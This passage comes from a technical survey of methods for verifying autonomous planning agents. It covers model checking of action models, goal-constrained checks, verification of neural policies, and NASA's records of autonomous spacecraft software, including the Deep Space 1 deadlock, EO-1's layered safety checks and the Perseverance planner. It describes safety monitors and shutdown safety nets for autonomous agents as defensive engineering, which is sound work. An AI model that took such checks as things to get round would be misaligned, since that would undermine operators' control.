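:: loc == DOCK  && !people -> loc = AISLE
:: loc == STORE && !people -> loc = AISLE
:: loc == AISLE            -> loc = DOCK
:: loc == AISLE            -> loc = STORE
:: loc == STORE && !loaded -> loaded = true
:: loc == DOCK  && loaded  -> loaded = false
:: people                  -> people = false
:: !people                 -> people = true
od
```

On each pass, SPIN tries every line whose guard is true, so it checks every order in which the robot and the people could act. The limit "never among people" becomes `[] !(loc == AISLE && people)`, where `[]` is SPIN's notation for G.

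The shortest counterexample has three steps: the people leave, the robot enters the Aisle from the Dock, and someone walks in. An engineer replays the steps from the initial state and checks whether each could happen in the real warehouse. All three could, so the warehouse needed a gate. If one of the steps were impossible, such as loading goods at the Dock, the model would be missing a precondition, and the engineer should repair the model instead of adding a gate. A counterexample is hardest to interpret when all its steps are possible but the agent would supposedly never choose them.

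### Counterexamples that no planner would produce

Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, argue that engineers should discard counterexamples of this last kind. They consider systems that act only on plans from a sound planner, meaning one whose plans always reach the goal in the model. In their first example, starting a microwave oven with the door open causes an error, and a model checker reports this one-step sequence as a violation. But if the goal is to heat food, the planner would return "close the door, start the oven" instead, because the one-step sequence doesn't heat the food.

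Their second example comes from earlier work with SPIN. A planner had to schedule five activities that each produce a block of data, using a buffer that holds four blocks and two activities that empty it. SPIN found a schedule that ran both emptying activities first, while the buffer was still empty, leaving no room for the fifth block. A sound planner would have rejected this schedule because the goal was to schedule all five activities. Such false alarms can lead designers to add restrictions that block useful behaviour, and to overlook real faults among the false alarms.

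Shrinah and Eder define a valid counterexample as a sequence of actions that breaks the limit, reaches the goal, and is not redundant, meaning no subsequence of it would also reach the goal. They search for one as follows, where p is the limit, g is the goal, and F means "at some point".

1. Check that the goal is reachable.
2. Add "g is false" to every guard, so that each run stops when it reaches the goal.
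3. Have the model checker verify ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g).

A run that violates this formula breaks the limit and reaches the goal. The run stops at the goal, so it cannot break the limit afterwards. Shrinah and Eder prove that if no such run exists, every plan for that goal from that initial state obeys the limit throughout. The first step matters because the formula is trivially true when the goal is unreachable. A planner can do the same check if one adds "the limit is broken" to the task as a PDDL3 trajectory constraint. Any plan it finds is then an unsafe plan for the original goal.

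They tried both methods on Cave Diving, a competition domain in which a diver carries up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for each swim or photograph. The goal is to photograph location L1 and return to the surface. The limit is that the diver must never be underwater away from the entrance without a full tank to hand. They ran four checks. The third used only SPIN, and the others used both SPIN and the planner MIPS-XXL.

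| Check | Counterexample | Reason for discarding it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | Prepare one tank, enter, swim to L1 (3 actions) | The diver takes no photograph |
| Limit, with only the photograph as the goal | Prepare two tanks, enter, swim, take the photograph (5 actions) | The goal omits the return |
| Limit and full goal, but runs continue past the goal | Complete the mission with four tanks, re-enter and swim out again (11 actions) | The diver drowns after reaching the goal |
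| Limit and full goal, and runs stop at the goal | None | – |

The last result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the check would have passed regardless of how well the model represented oxygen. A diver without a tank at L1 cannot swim back to the surface, so no sequence of actions could both drown the diver and reach the goal. This kind of check will pass whenever the accident makes the goal unreachable. It can fail when the accident harms someone else, because a robot that drives through a crowd can still deliver its load.

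The ban on redundant plans causes another problem when the model includes outside events. Suppose a worker walks in behind the robot and later leaves, and the robot completes its delivery. The sequence would still reach the goal without the worker's two moves, so the definition treats it as redundant and discards the accident. In practice SPIN would still report the sequence, because the encoding stops runs at the goal but doesn't remove detours on the way. Shrinah and Eder's proof doesn't address such detours, but keeping them is better for safety.

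They measured how adding the goal affected the number of states searched, using artificial models made of counters. One model had four counters that ran from 0 to 31, giving about a million states. The goal was at 14 on one counter, and an error was placed anywhere from 1 to 31 on the same counter. When the error came before the goal, the goal-constrained search examined more states than the ordinary one because it had to continue from the error to the goal. When the error came after the goal, the constrained search had to be exhaustive to show that no valid counterexample existed. In a second model with no errors, SPIN examined fewer states with the goal than without it. MIPS-XXL examined more once the goal was over three steps away, because the compiled constraint made the model larger.

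### When the agent is not a sound planner

Each counterexample that Shrinah and Eder discard is a real danger for some other kind of agent. A learned policy or a language-model agent may act without computing a plan, and could swim out with one tank. An operator who asks for a photograph but forgets to mention the return would get the five-step plan even from a sound planner. An agent that keeps working after its first task could go back into the water with no oxygen.

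Shrinah and Eder call a goal without the return "illegal", but nothing in the action model prevents someone from supplying it. The diver's protection therefore depends on the wording of the goal, which is a poor place to put an operating limit because the goal changes with every task. The goal-constrained result also covers only one goal and one initial state, so an evaluator would have to repeat the check for each goal the agent might receive.

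Neither check can therefore replace the other. The ordinary check is the right default when the evaluator doesn't know how the agent chooses its actions. The goal-constrained check is useful for debugging a model that only a planner will use, where excessive restrictions, such as the warehouse rule that made delivery impossible, are a problem.

GRAVITAS, a planning framework for autonomous systems, uses a model checker as its planner, which makes it easier to defend the assumption that the planner is sound. The checker searches for a run that reaches the goal, and the system uses that run as its plan. The plan is correct in the model by construction, but the system's actual surroundings may differ from the model.

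### Checking the program that decides

Fisher, Dennis and Webster check an agent's decision program directly in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. They consider systems with separate layers, such as an aircraft whose autopilot handles continuous flight while another program chooses the destination and responds to faults. This decision program receives mostly yes-or-no alerts, such as "fuel is below the threshold", so it has a limited set of choices to explore even though the aircraft's motion is continuous.

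They write these programs in Gwendolen, a belief-desire-intention language. A belief is an entry in the program's database, such as "there are people in the Aisle", and may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is currently pursuing. Rules connect them. For example, a rule can make the program enter the Aisle if its goal is to deliver and its database contains "the Aisle is empty".

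The model checker AJPF runs the agent program itself along every possible branch, so nobody has to write a separate model of the program. It supplies every combination of inputs instead of using a model of the world. Whenever the agent could receive a perception, AJPF explores one branch in which the agent receives it and one in which it doesn't. This avoids assumptions about how the world behaves, but each extra yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations.

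In one example, a robot searches for survivors after an earthquake. Fisher and colleagues verified that

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

where □ means "always" and B means "the program has the belief that". In other words, the robot never concludes that it can leave unless it has recorded a survivor or recorded that the area is empty. A survivor may still be lying under the rubble, undetected. If one assumes that the sensors detect every survivor and the motors work, it follows that the robot either finds the person or the area really is empty. Engineers have to establish those assumptions by other means, such as tests of the sensors.

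For a satellite, they verified that whenever the program records that the satellite is off its path, it eventually forms an intention to return. They could not verify that the satellite always stays on its path, because gas from a broken fuel line can push it off. They found several bugs when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite would get back to its path. In one, a message requesting a new position during the recovery could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

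They also translated three of the British "Rules of the Air" into formal properties for an unmanned aircraft. One rule requires an aircraft to turn right when another approaches head-on. In the formal version, if the program believes an object is approaching, it believes that its direction is to the right. The property concerns only the program's record of its direction, so it would still hold if a jammed rudder kept the aircraft from turning.

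All these guarantees cover the program's choices, not their outcomes. Fisher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that nobody can model the real world precisely, and that people judge one another in a similar way, by whether someone made the safest choice given what they knew. Judging choices is useful after an accident, because it separates a program that proceeded despite a recorded danger from one that had no record of it. But it does little to protect the worker who walks in behind the robot, since the program passes the check if it entered an Aisle that it had recorded as empty. A program that never records people at all would also satisfy the rule "never enter while believing that people are there". Fisher and colleagues accept that the accuracy of beliefs needs its own analysis, and they had not yet dealt with agents that plan or learn.

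### Checking a learned policy

A neural network has no readable rules or beliefs that a formula could refer to. When used as a policy, it takes the state as a list of numbers and scores each action, and the agent performs the highest-scoring action.

According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), the most mature tools check one decision at a time. They can check, for example, that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses "forward", for any sensor readings within a given margin of error. These checks need no model of the environment, but the problem is still NP-hard, so the time can grow exponentially with the size of the policy's neural network. One way to reduce the size of the network being checked is to give the final choice of action to a small separate module, as in *Verifiable Foundation Models for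 Robot Safety* (2026). Existing tools can then check that module against rules about measurable quantities such as distances.

A policy can pass every such check and still reach an unsafe state after many steps. The warehouse robot's decision to enter an empty Aisle is correct on its own. To find the accident, a checker has to combine the policy with a model of what happens next, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to list.

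Predicate abstraction reduces that number by grouping states. A predicate is a condition such as x ≥ y, and two states belong to the same group if every chosen predicate has the same truth value in both. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) adapted the method to policies. The following battery problem is based on a small example from that paper. Let x be a robot's charge and y the charge it needs to get back to its charger, both whole numbers from 0 to 5. The only action, Work, requires x ≥ y and uses one unit of charge. A state is unsafe if x < y.

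The predicate x ≥ y divides the 36 states into a safe group of 21 and an unsafe group of 15. An action links one group to another if it leads from at least one state in the first to a state in the second. Work links the safe group to the unsafe one, since a robot with x = y = 1 ends up with no charge and one unit still to travel. If the policy chooses Work only when x > y, no state in the safe group leads to the unsafe group, so a robot that starts safe stays safe. The same argument would work for a battery that held a million units.

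Grouping states keeps every real path but can add false ones, because a path can enter a group at one state and leave it from a different one. The policy is therefore safe in the model if no path through the groups leads to an unsafe state, but a path that does lead to one is only a possible violation.

To test for a link, the program gives a solver three conditions: the state is in the first group, the network chooses the action there, and the next state is in the second group. The network makes this computationally demanding because each hidden neuron outputs either zero or its input, whichever is larger, so 128 neurons give up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases, although specialised solvers can rule out many at once. Each test involves only one decision, whereas bounded model checking, which looks for violations up to a fixed number of steps, needs a copy of the network for every step.

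In the 2022 work, people chose the predicates by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice with a loop:

1. Look for a path between groups from the start to an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. Try to follow the path in the original model, running the network at each step. If this succeeds, the policy is unsafe.
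3. If it fails, add predicates that split the groups responsible for the false path, and start again.

Every round separates at least two states from the same group, and the number of states is finite, so the loop eventually gives the right answer, though it can take a long time.

### How large a policy can be

The 2023 experiments covered 27 policies for stacking blocks, solving sliding-tile puzzles and transporting packages. Each policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With a limit of 12 hours per policy, the method proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The slowest proof took 11.7 hours. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv also found the six violations, sometimes faster, but it proved none of the policies safe.

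Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the method to actions with random outcomes, to bound the probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state. The extended method completed the analysis for 16 of 32 policies with networks of the same sizes. For one policy that stacks four blocks, it took about two hours to establish that the probability is between 17% and 19%. For several sliding-tile and transport policies, it ran out of time or memory after narrowing the range only to between 10% and 100%. General-purpose probabilistic checkers solved just one of the 32. The bounds also depend on the probabilities the modeller specified, such as how often a block slips.

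Exhaustive checks succeed much less often on harder tasks. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) used 26 tasks that Jain and colleagues had published in 2025, with state spaces ranging from at least 10⁴ to at least 10⁴⁵ states. With 24 hours per task, predicate abstraction proved four neural policies safe and one unsafe, and ran out of time on the other 21. Running those 21 policies from sampled starting states produced unsafe runs for 18 of them. An evaluator should therefore try sampling first, and save exhaustive checking for policies in which sampling finds no unsafe runs.

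Putrich and colleagues also trained networks whose hidden neurons compute "and" or "or" instead of arithmetic, using the original policies as teachers. Depending on the training method, the checker decided 12 or 16 of the 26 tasks, and one proof took 43 seconds, compared with over six hours for the teacher. The training method with 16 decisions often produced worse policies, which in some domains reached the goal much less often than their teachers. A proof about the new network doesn't apply to its teacher. In the transport domain, for example, the new network was safe but its teacher was not. A safe policy may also never reach the goal, for example because it goes in circles forever.

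When a policy fails, its designer can use the methods in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* to check whether any policy would have been safe from the same starting state. If no policy would have been, retraining won't help, and the designer has to change the equipment or the starting conditions.

### What happens when the model is too large

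The networks that Vinzent and colleagues checked have at most 128 hidden neurons, and the "and"/"or" networks of Putrich and colleagues have at most 512. A large language model has billions of parameters and reads text instead of a short list of whole numbers, so these methods are far from able to check one. The methods also need the network's weights and a formal model of the task, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out, and an outside evaluator often has neither. Checking only the action model avoids the problem of network size because it covers every choice the agent could make, but it also reports violations that a well-behaved agent would never commit.

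Even without a network, there can be too many states to fit in memory. Searching only to a fixed depth can avoid this, but the result is much weaker. In the 2022 experiments, bounded model checking of a policy for six blocks covered four to six steps in 12 hours, depending on the network, so it would have missed an accident on the seventh step.

The other option is to simplify the model. Predicate abstraction can raise a false alarm or fail to finish, but it cannot hide a violation in the original model. Simplifications made by hand don't guarantee this. To let their tools search all of the Cave Diving domain, Shrinah and Eder reduced it to a single diver and changed some of the actions. Their result applies to the original domain only if every dangerous behaviour there has a counterpart in the smaller version, which would need a separate proof.

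## What spacecraft operations have shown

Exhaustively checking a model cannot show where it differs from the machine, so evidence of those differences has to come from running the machine. NASA has let planning software command spacecraft since 1999, and its engineers have described in detail what went wrong.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test new technology, including an ion engine and the Remote Agent, a program that could run the spacecraft. Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they sent the Remote Agent goals, and it worked out the commands on board. Its planner used a model of the spacecraft to produce a plan. An executive program turned the plan into commands and tracked their progress, and a diagnosis program inferred from sensor data which parts had failed.

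The executive ran many tasks at once, so one might try to turn a camera on while another tried to turn it off. To prevent such conflicts, each task had to lock a property, such as "the camera is on", in a shared table before making it true. A background program called the daemon compared this table with a database of what was true on board. If a locked property was no longer true, the daemon interrupted the tasks that relied on it.

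*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how their group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked this part of the executive with SPIN in 1997. They translated about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand into 500 lines of Promela, which took about 12 person-weeks, and then spent about a week on the checking. They wanted to show that every task releases its locks before it ends, and that when a locked property fails, every task relying on it eventually stops.

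The group found five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. Each search typically took 20 seconds or less. The executive's programmers said they probably would not have found these errors otherwise. All five were real errors in the Lisp code, but the group had simplified the code informally, so the model may have left out others.

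One error was in how the daemon went to sleep. After each check, it read a counter to see whether anything had changed in the meantime, and slept if nothing had. If a property failed after the daemon read the counter but before it went to sleep, the daemon missed the signal and the failure went undetected.

### A deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999 for a two-day experiment. At about 7:00 the next morning, controllers noticed that the agent had not turned off the ion engine on schedule (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*). The spacecraft was healthy, but the agent's executive was stuck.

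Two of its tasks, here called A and B, depended on each other's signals. A waited for event 1 and then signalled event 2, while B waited for event 2 and then signalled event 1. A counter recorded how many times event 1 had occurred. A repeated four steps:

1. Compare the counter with the value it had last time.
2. If the two are equal, sleep until event 1 next occurs.
3. Store the counter's current value.
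4. Signal event 2.

The comparison was meant to stop A from sleeping through a signal that arrived while it was busy. But the computer could switch to B between steps 1 and 2. Suppose the counter and A's stored value are both 7.

| Order | What happens | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A compares 7 with 7, so it is due to sleep | 7 |
| 2 | B signals event 1, then sleeps until event 2 | 8 |
| 3 | A sleeps until the next event 1 | 8 |

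Now only B can wake A and only A can wake B, so they are deadlocked. Putting steps 1 and 2 in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt, prevents this.

The daemon had the same flaw in 1997, and the group had recommended the same remedy. But the code that failed in flight was in a different part of the executive, which programmers wrote after the SPIN analysis ended. More than 300 hours of system testing also missed the error. A test covers only the timings that occur on the test machine, whereas SPIN checks every order in which the tasks could run.

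The Ames group then tried to find the fault without being told where it was. They received the source code on a Friday. Some members read it and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled those lines and found the deadlock with a model checker by Sunday. The test was not entirely blind, because the group knew the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. The result is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspected error of this kind, but weaker evidence that a routine check would have found it.

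Checking the planner's action model would not have revealed the fault, which was in the program that carried out the plan. The plan itself included turning the engine off. An action model specifies which actions the agent could take next, but it doesn't make the agent take one. An agent that freezes stays in a reachable state, so a proof that it cannot reach a forbidden state still holds. That proof is enough for the warehouse robot because, if it froze in the Aisle, it would be alone behind a locked gate. But an engine left running keeps changing the spacecraft's course, and an instrument left on keeps getting hotter. To prevent such harm, something else must act when the agent doesn't.

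### The safety net

On Deep Space 1, either the ground or the spacecraft's fault protection software, which responds to dangerous conditions, could disable the Remote Agent completely with a single command. A small program in the ordinary flight software carried all messages between the Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. To shut down the Remote Agent, this program first cut off the messages and then stopped it, so the shutdown worked even if the Remote Agent's executive was stuck.

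The safety net also simplified testing. According to Nayak and colleagues, the Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, computing time or downlink capacity, or by sending improper commands. The team tested for overuse with a script that deliberately used up those resources. To catch improper commands, engineers reviewed the commands from the expected scenarios, and a program checked them against the flight rules. The safety net would not have undone a harmful command that had already gone through.

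After the deadlock, controllers collected data from the executive and ended the experiment. The team found the cause by late that afternoon and wrote a correction, but the mission's managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock seemed unlikely to recur. That Friday, the uncorrected program ran in a new six-hour scenario and completed the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives.

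In that run, supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so the Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence. Its record of the spacecraft then no longer matched the spacecraft's actual state, though this turned out to be harmless.

The planner's tests had gaps too. They were based on the spacecraft taking at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. On the first day in flight, the planner had a slightly different problem to solve from the one the team had tested, because the file of asteroid targets on board was not the one on the test machine. It searched for a plan differently than it had in the ground tests, but still found a correct one.

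### Layers of checks on Earth Observing-1

Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) was a NASA satellite that took images of the Earth. From 2003, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gradually gave control of it to a program called the Autonomous Sciencecraft. If an image of a volcano showed fresh lava, for example, the program could schedule another image without waiting for instructions from the ground. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, by Cichy, Chien and colleagues, describes the program's three layers.

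| Layer | What it does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| CASPER, the planner | Schedules activities such as imaging, over tens of minutes | Whether the plan satisfies the constraints in its model |
| SCL, the executive | Turns each activity into commands, over seconds | Whether current conditions allow each command |
| Flight software | Operates the spacecraft | Whether a command from any source would endanger the spacecraft |

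The flight software was already running the satellite before the experiment, and it treated commands from SCL like commands from the ground. Operators could cut off SCL's commands at a single interface, much as they could on Deep Space 1.

To decide what each layer should check, experts on each part of the spacecraft listed the ways in which the new software could damage it. One was leaving an instrument on until it overheated. Hyperion, one of the two imaging instruments, could stay on for no more than 19 minutes, and the other, the Advanced Land Imager, for no more than 60. The team guarded against overheating at four levels:

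1. The operations procedure was to find the "off" command that followed each "on" command and verify that the time between them was within the limit.
2. In CASPER's model, an activity that used an instrument always included turning it on and turning it off within the limit.
3. SCL timed how long the instrument had been on and sent an "off" command if the time was too long.
4. The flight software shut the instrument down if it stayed on too long.

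If SCL had frozen after turning Hyperion on, as the executive on Deep Space 1 froze with the engine running, CASPER's plan would still have been correct, but SCL could not have carried it out. SCL's timer might have frozen too, leaving the flight software to turn the instrument off. The flight software also monitored Hyperion's temperature, according to Tran, Chien and colleagues in *Safe Agents in Space*, so it could have protected the instrument even if the 19-minute limit had been wrong. Cichy and colleagues still did not consider the flight software foolproof, and wanted the upper layers to avoid every hazard it was supposed to catch.

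### Translating the model into checks

CASPER and SCL had to enforce many of the same constraints. If people write each constraint twice, the two versions can differ, so the team used a program to generate some of SCL's checks from CASPER's model. The generated code checked that enough of any resource an activity needed was available and that the spacecraft was in any state the activity required. It also followed any order the model set for activities.

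For example, the satellite's data recorder could hold 63 files. CASPER's model specified how many new files each recording would create, and SCL's generated check allowed a recording to start only if

files on the recorder + new files ≤ 63

With 60 files on the recorder, SCL would allow a recording that created three more but refuse one that created four. CASPER had already done this calculation when it made the plan, but it used a forecast of the file count, while SCL used the current count. If a downlink failed and the old files were still on the recorder, the forecast would be wrong and SCL would stop the recording.

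A check generated from a model detects when the spacecraft departs from that model, but it cannot detect a mistake in the model, because it contains the same mistake. For example, Cichy and colleagues write that Hyperion's cover must be open during a calibration, but the model in their example and the check generated from it both require the cover to be closed. This may be only an error in the paper, but the translation would copy a mistake in the flight model too.

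For this reason the team also wrote a separate safety monitor for testing. Its developers worked without knowledge of the CASPER and SCL models. The monitor read the commands the software sent and tracked each safety constraint with a separate small state machine. But its list of constraints came from the same expert review, so it could not catch a hazard the experts had overlooked.

According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the team left several of SCL's checks on time-critical commands out of the version that flew, because data about the spacecraft's condition arrived too irregularly for SCL to check every command in time. SCL sent those commands without the extra protection, much as the original flight software would have.

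### How the team tested it

Each test simulated seven days of operations. The team identified 38 parameters that could vary, 22 for the spacecraft's state and 16 for its goals and schedule. Even with two values for each, there would be 2³⁸ combinations, or about 270 billion. A test took around two hours, and the team had time for about 2,400 tests.

The team therefore started from a typical mission and varied its parameters. Each parameter had five values, including the lowest extreme, the expected value and the highest extreme. Changing one parameter at a time took about 150 tests. Trying every pair of values for every pair of parameters would have taken 17,575 tests, so the team planned to use a standard method that combines many pairs in each test and would need fewer than 100. Other tests drew values at random or changed the spacecraft's state unexpectedly during a run.

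In the first six months, the automated tests covered more than six years of simulated operations. The team sent a new version to the satellite only after that version had run without an identified failure for a simulated year on ordinary computers, a month on processor boards with the flight operating system, and a week on the most realistic test machines. The ordinary computers could run many tests quickly but could not reproduce the satellite's timing.

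The software had to complete four tasks five times each in flight: taking an image, sending it to Earth, using its content to decide whether to keep it, and using its content to decide what to photograph next. It met this target in May 2004. The target was based only on successes, but the flight log also records failures. On 1 April an image-processing step timed out, and on 7 April the processor restarted in the middle of an analysis.

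The software became the satellite's main operations system. By August 2005, it had been running full-time since January and had taken more than 3,000 images. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that it stayed in use until 2017.

### What went wrong on EO-1

JPL counted about 25 anomalies over 22 months, and the mission lost images in four of them. Anomalies were more frequent after new software releases. Programming errors and operators' commands caused some, but the most common cause was an incorrect model of the spacecraft. The mission had no realistic test machine with all the hardware, and the simulators it used instead were based on wrong assumptions. For example, commands took several seconds longer to reach the real instruments than the simulated ones. An image took only eight seconds, so the team changed the model so that commands went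 out earlier.

Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies in detail, including one from July 2004 in which SCL blocked a downlink. The model required the transceiver's current and voltage to be at the right level before it was switched on, but they reach that level only afterwards. SCL also kept the recorder from being erased because the images had not reached the ground, and operators sent them down manually. In action-model terms, an effect of switching on the transceiver had become a precondition for switching it on, so no plan could do it. A check that the goal was reachable would have found this error only if it had started from a state with the readings of a transceiver that was off. The test machine had no transceiver, and its simulator always reported the levels of one that was already on.

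In January 2005, operators switched on the transceiver themselves for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to be switched on only if it was off, so CASPER found a conflict with the next scheduled contact and removed that contact from the plan. The operators later switched the transceiver off, but too late to restore the contact. Like the worker who walked into the Aisle, the operators caused a change that the planner's model did not include.

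The other two anomalies were false alarms about completed work. In April 2004, a bug in the flight software made a successful image-processing step look like a failure. CASPER had already committed to the next step and could not withdraw it, but SCL blocked it, and CASPER then removed a later step that also depended on the result. In February 2005, an instrument cover closed, but SCL missed the report because the processor was too busy, so it sent the close command again. Tran and colleagues suggest checking more than one reading to deal with such false alarms.

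In all four cases, the software either blocked a safe action or repeated a harmless command. The team fixed both transceiver problems by deleting a constraint from the model. These cases do not show that the models were generally too strict, because unnecessary constraints are more likely than missing ones to appear in a record of anomalies. A constraint that is too strict soon causes a missed contact or a lost image, which people notice, while a missing constraint has no visible effect until the software does something dangerous that the constraint would have prevented.

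### The planner on the Perseverance rover

After EO-1's planner began operating, two small technology demonstrations also flew planners. IPEX ran CASPER for 14 months in 2013 and 2014, and ASTERIA ran a planner called MEXEC for about two weeks in 2019. The Perseverance rover on Mars, a much more valuable spacecraft, has used an onboard planner in routine operations since 5 October 2023.

Before then, people on Earth gave each of the rover's activities a fixed start time and a generous allowance for delays. The rover often finished early and then waited, using energy to stay awake. With the planner, people still choose the activities and set limits on when each may happen, but the rover sets the exact times. The planner reschedules when an activity fails or takes more or less time than expected. It also has to schedule time to heat motors and instruments before use and time for the rover to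 sleep while its battery recharges.

The rover's computer is far slower than a modern phone, so once the planner has placed an activity in a schedule, it doesn't move it to make room for another. This makes the planner fast, but it can miss a schedule that would have fitted everything in. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) outlines an argument that the planner always finishes, because every part of the algorithm has a bounded input. To make this argument work, the developers replaced a numerical calculation of heating times with a table.

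The rover team considered EO-1's kind of testing insufficient because the rover's activities and surroundings are less predictable than a satellite's. They mainly tested individual functions, such as heating and waking up. They also turned real plans from about 500 sols (Martian days) of earlier operations into tests. In mid-2023 they let the planner control the rover for about half an hour with dummy activities, and later for a whole sol with real ones. In routine use, the planner could at first shift activities but not reorder them. Later it could also reorder them and add optional ones when there was spare energy.

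By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, and the rover had driven 17.4 km under its control. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports more than 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025. Over more than 300 sols, the rover completed 96% of the optional activities, which added almost 8% to its planned work. This planner is separate from the generative AI that NASA tested for planning the rover's routes in two demonstrations ending on 10 December 2025 (NASA, 2026).

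Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, reports that 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports since October 2023 concerned the new planning system, including its ground tools. None made the team return to the old method. Six of the 25 involved failed activities. Waldram attributes 3.5 of these to flawed heating data, 1.5 to the planner's own software and one to a ground process, counting each shared cause as half. As on EO-1, the model of the spacecraft caused more problems than the planning software that used it.

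The planner also meets one limit in a wasteful way. The battery charges while the rover sleeps, and the planner must not let it charge beyond 99.999%. The planner therefore keeps the rover's computer awake to use up energy, which drains the battery more than leaving the spare energy unused would. The limit restricts only the battery's maximum charge, so it does not stop the planner from using energy that the team wanted to save.

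### Failure rates and comparisons

A single flight can show that a method is feasible or that a certain kind of failure happens, but estimating how often serious failures happen takes many more. Suppose each of Perseverance's plans had the same independent probability p of destroying the rover. The probability of no loss in 384 plans would be (1 − p)³⁸⁴, which is above 5% for any p below about 0.8%. The record alone is therefore compatible with losing a rover as often as once every 130 plans, or about every eight months. The risk is probably far lower, judging by the rover's design, testing and fault protection.

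Rates of smaller failures are also hard to estimate. EO-1's anomalies clustered around software releases, so their average rate doesn't predict the rate in a month without a release. Totals depend on how people count. For the Remote Agent's simpler test machines, Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months, while Nayak and colleagues report over 800 in six months.

None of the missions flew a second spacecraft under the old method for comparison. EO-1's annual operating cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and JPL credits the new software with about half of the saving, but that share is the mission manager's estimate. JPL also reports a hundredfold increase in "science return", the ratio of the data the satellite collected to the data it sent down. A high ratio means the satellite discarded most of its data, but it does not measure whether scientists learned more.

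The missions also provide little evidence about the proofs and exhaustive searches described earlier. The Ames group applied SPIN to the Remote Agent's executive, not to its planner's model. The engineers' accounts of EO-1 and Perseverance describe reviews, tests and layered checks, but no exhaustive search of a planning model for forbidden states. The missions' success therefore supports using those safeguards and having a simple way to turn the planner off.

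## Learning action models from recorded behaviour with guarantees

EO-1's planner failed most often because people had described the spacecraft incorrectly. A program can instead learn the action model from recordings of the agent at work. Many such programs look for any model that fits the recordings, but a model in which every action has the right effects and no preconditions fits any set of successes and still permits actions that will fail. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, proposed a more cautious method that later became the Safe Action Model (SAM) family of algorithms. It needs only recordings of successful actions, so the agent doesn't have to try actions that might go wrong.

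### Three rules and two recorded moves

A recording, or trajectory, alternates between states and actions. For each action, the program compares the state just before it with the state just after. It counts "not loaded" as a fact in its own right, alongside "loaded", and applies three rules:

1. A fact that was absent before a successful action is not a precondition of that action.
2. A fact that was absent before the action and present after it is an effect.
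3. Every fact that the first rule has not yet ruled out stays on the list of preconditions.

Suppose the warehouse robot has no rule about people, and the program has two recordings of it entering the Aisle from the Dock. The robot was unloaded the first time and loaded the second, and the Aisle was empty both times.

| Recordings so far | Listed preconditions | Listed effects | States that allow the move |
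|---|---|---|---|
| None | All ten facts, including contradictory ones | None | 0 of 12 |
| First | At the Dock, not in the Aisle, not at the Store, not loaded, no people | In the Aisle, not at the Dock | 1 |
| First and second | At the Dock, not in the Aisle, not at the Store, no people | Same | 2 |
| (True model) | At the Dock | Same | 4 |

Two of the leftover conditions do no harm, since a robot at the Dock is never anywhere else. The "no people" condition does matter, because the real robot would drive into a crowd. The program keeps the condition because neither recording shows the robot doing so. If a third recording showed the robot entering an occupied Aisle, the program would drop it.

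### What "safe" means here

Stern and Juba call a learned model safe if every action it allows is possible and leads to the state it predicts. To learn an action's preconditions, the learner starts with a list of every fact and removes only those that cannot be preconditions. The list therefore always contains the true preconditions, so the model never allows an action that is impossible.

The program can miss some of an action's effects. Suppose entering the Aisle also switches on a warning lamp, but the lamp was already on in every recording. The program won't learn this effect, but it will keep "lamp on" as a precondition, so it allows the move only when the lamp is already on and its prediction is still right. Any plan made with the learned model will therefore work on the real system, as long as the method's assumptions hold.

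A plan made with a safe model can still cause harm. After the third recording, a planner could use the model to send the robot through a crowd, and the plan would run exactly as predicted. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) connects this sense of safety to the ordinary one by explaining that if the planner respects a limit while planning with such a model, the execution will respect it too. Like PDDL3's `always` constraints, this approach restrains only an agent that takes its actions from a planner.

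The cost of this caution is that the planner misses some tasks that the agent could do. Stern and Juba prove that the following number of recordings is enough to keep such misses rare:

m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

- |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of state variables, and d is the largest number of values that any variable can take.
- ε is the highest acceptable probability of missing a solvable task.
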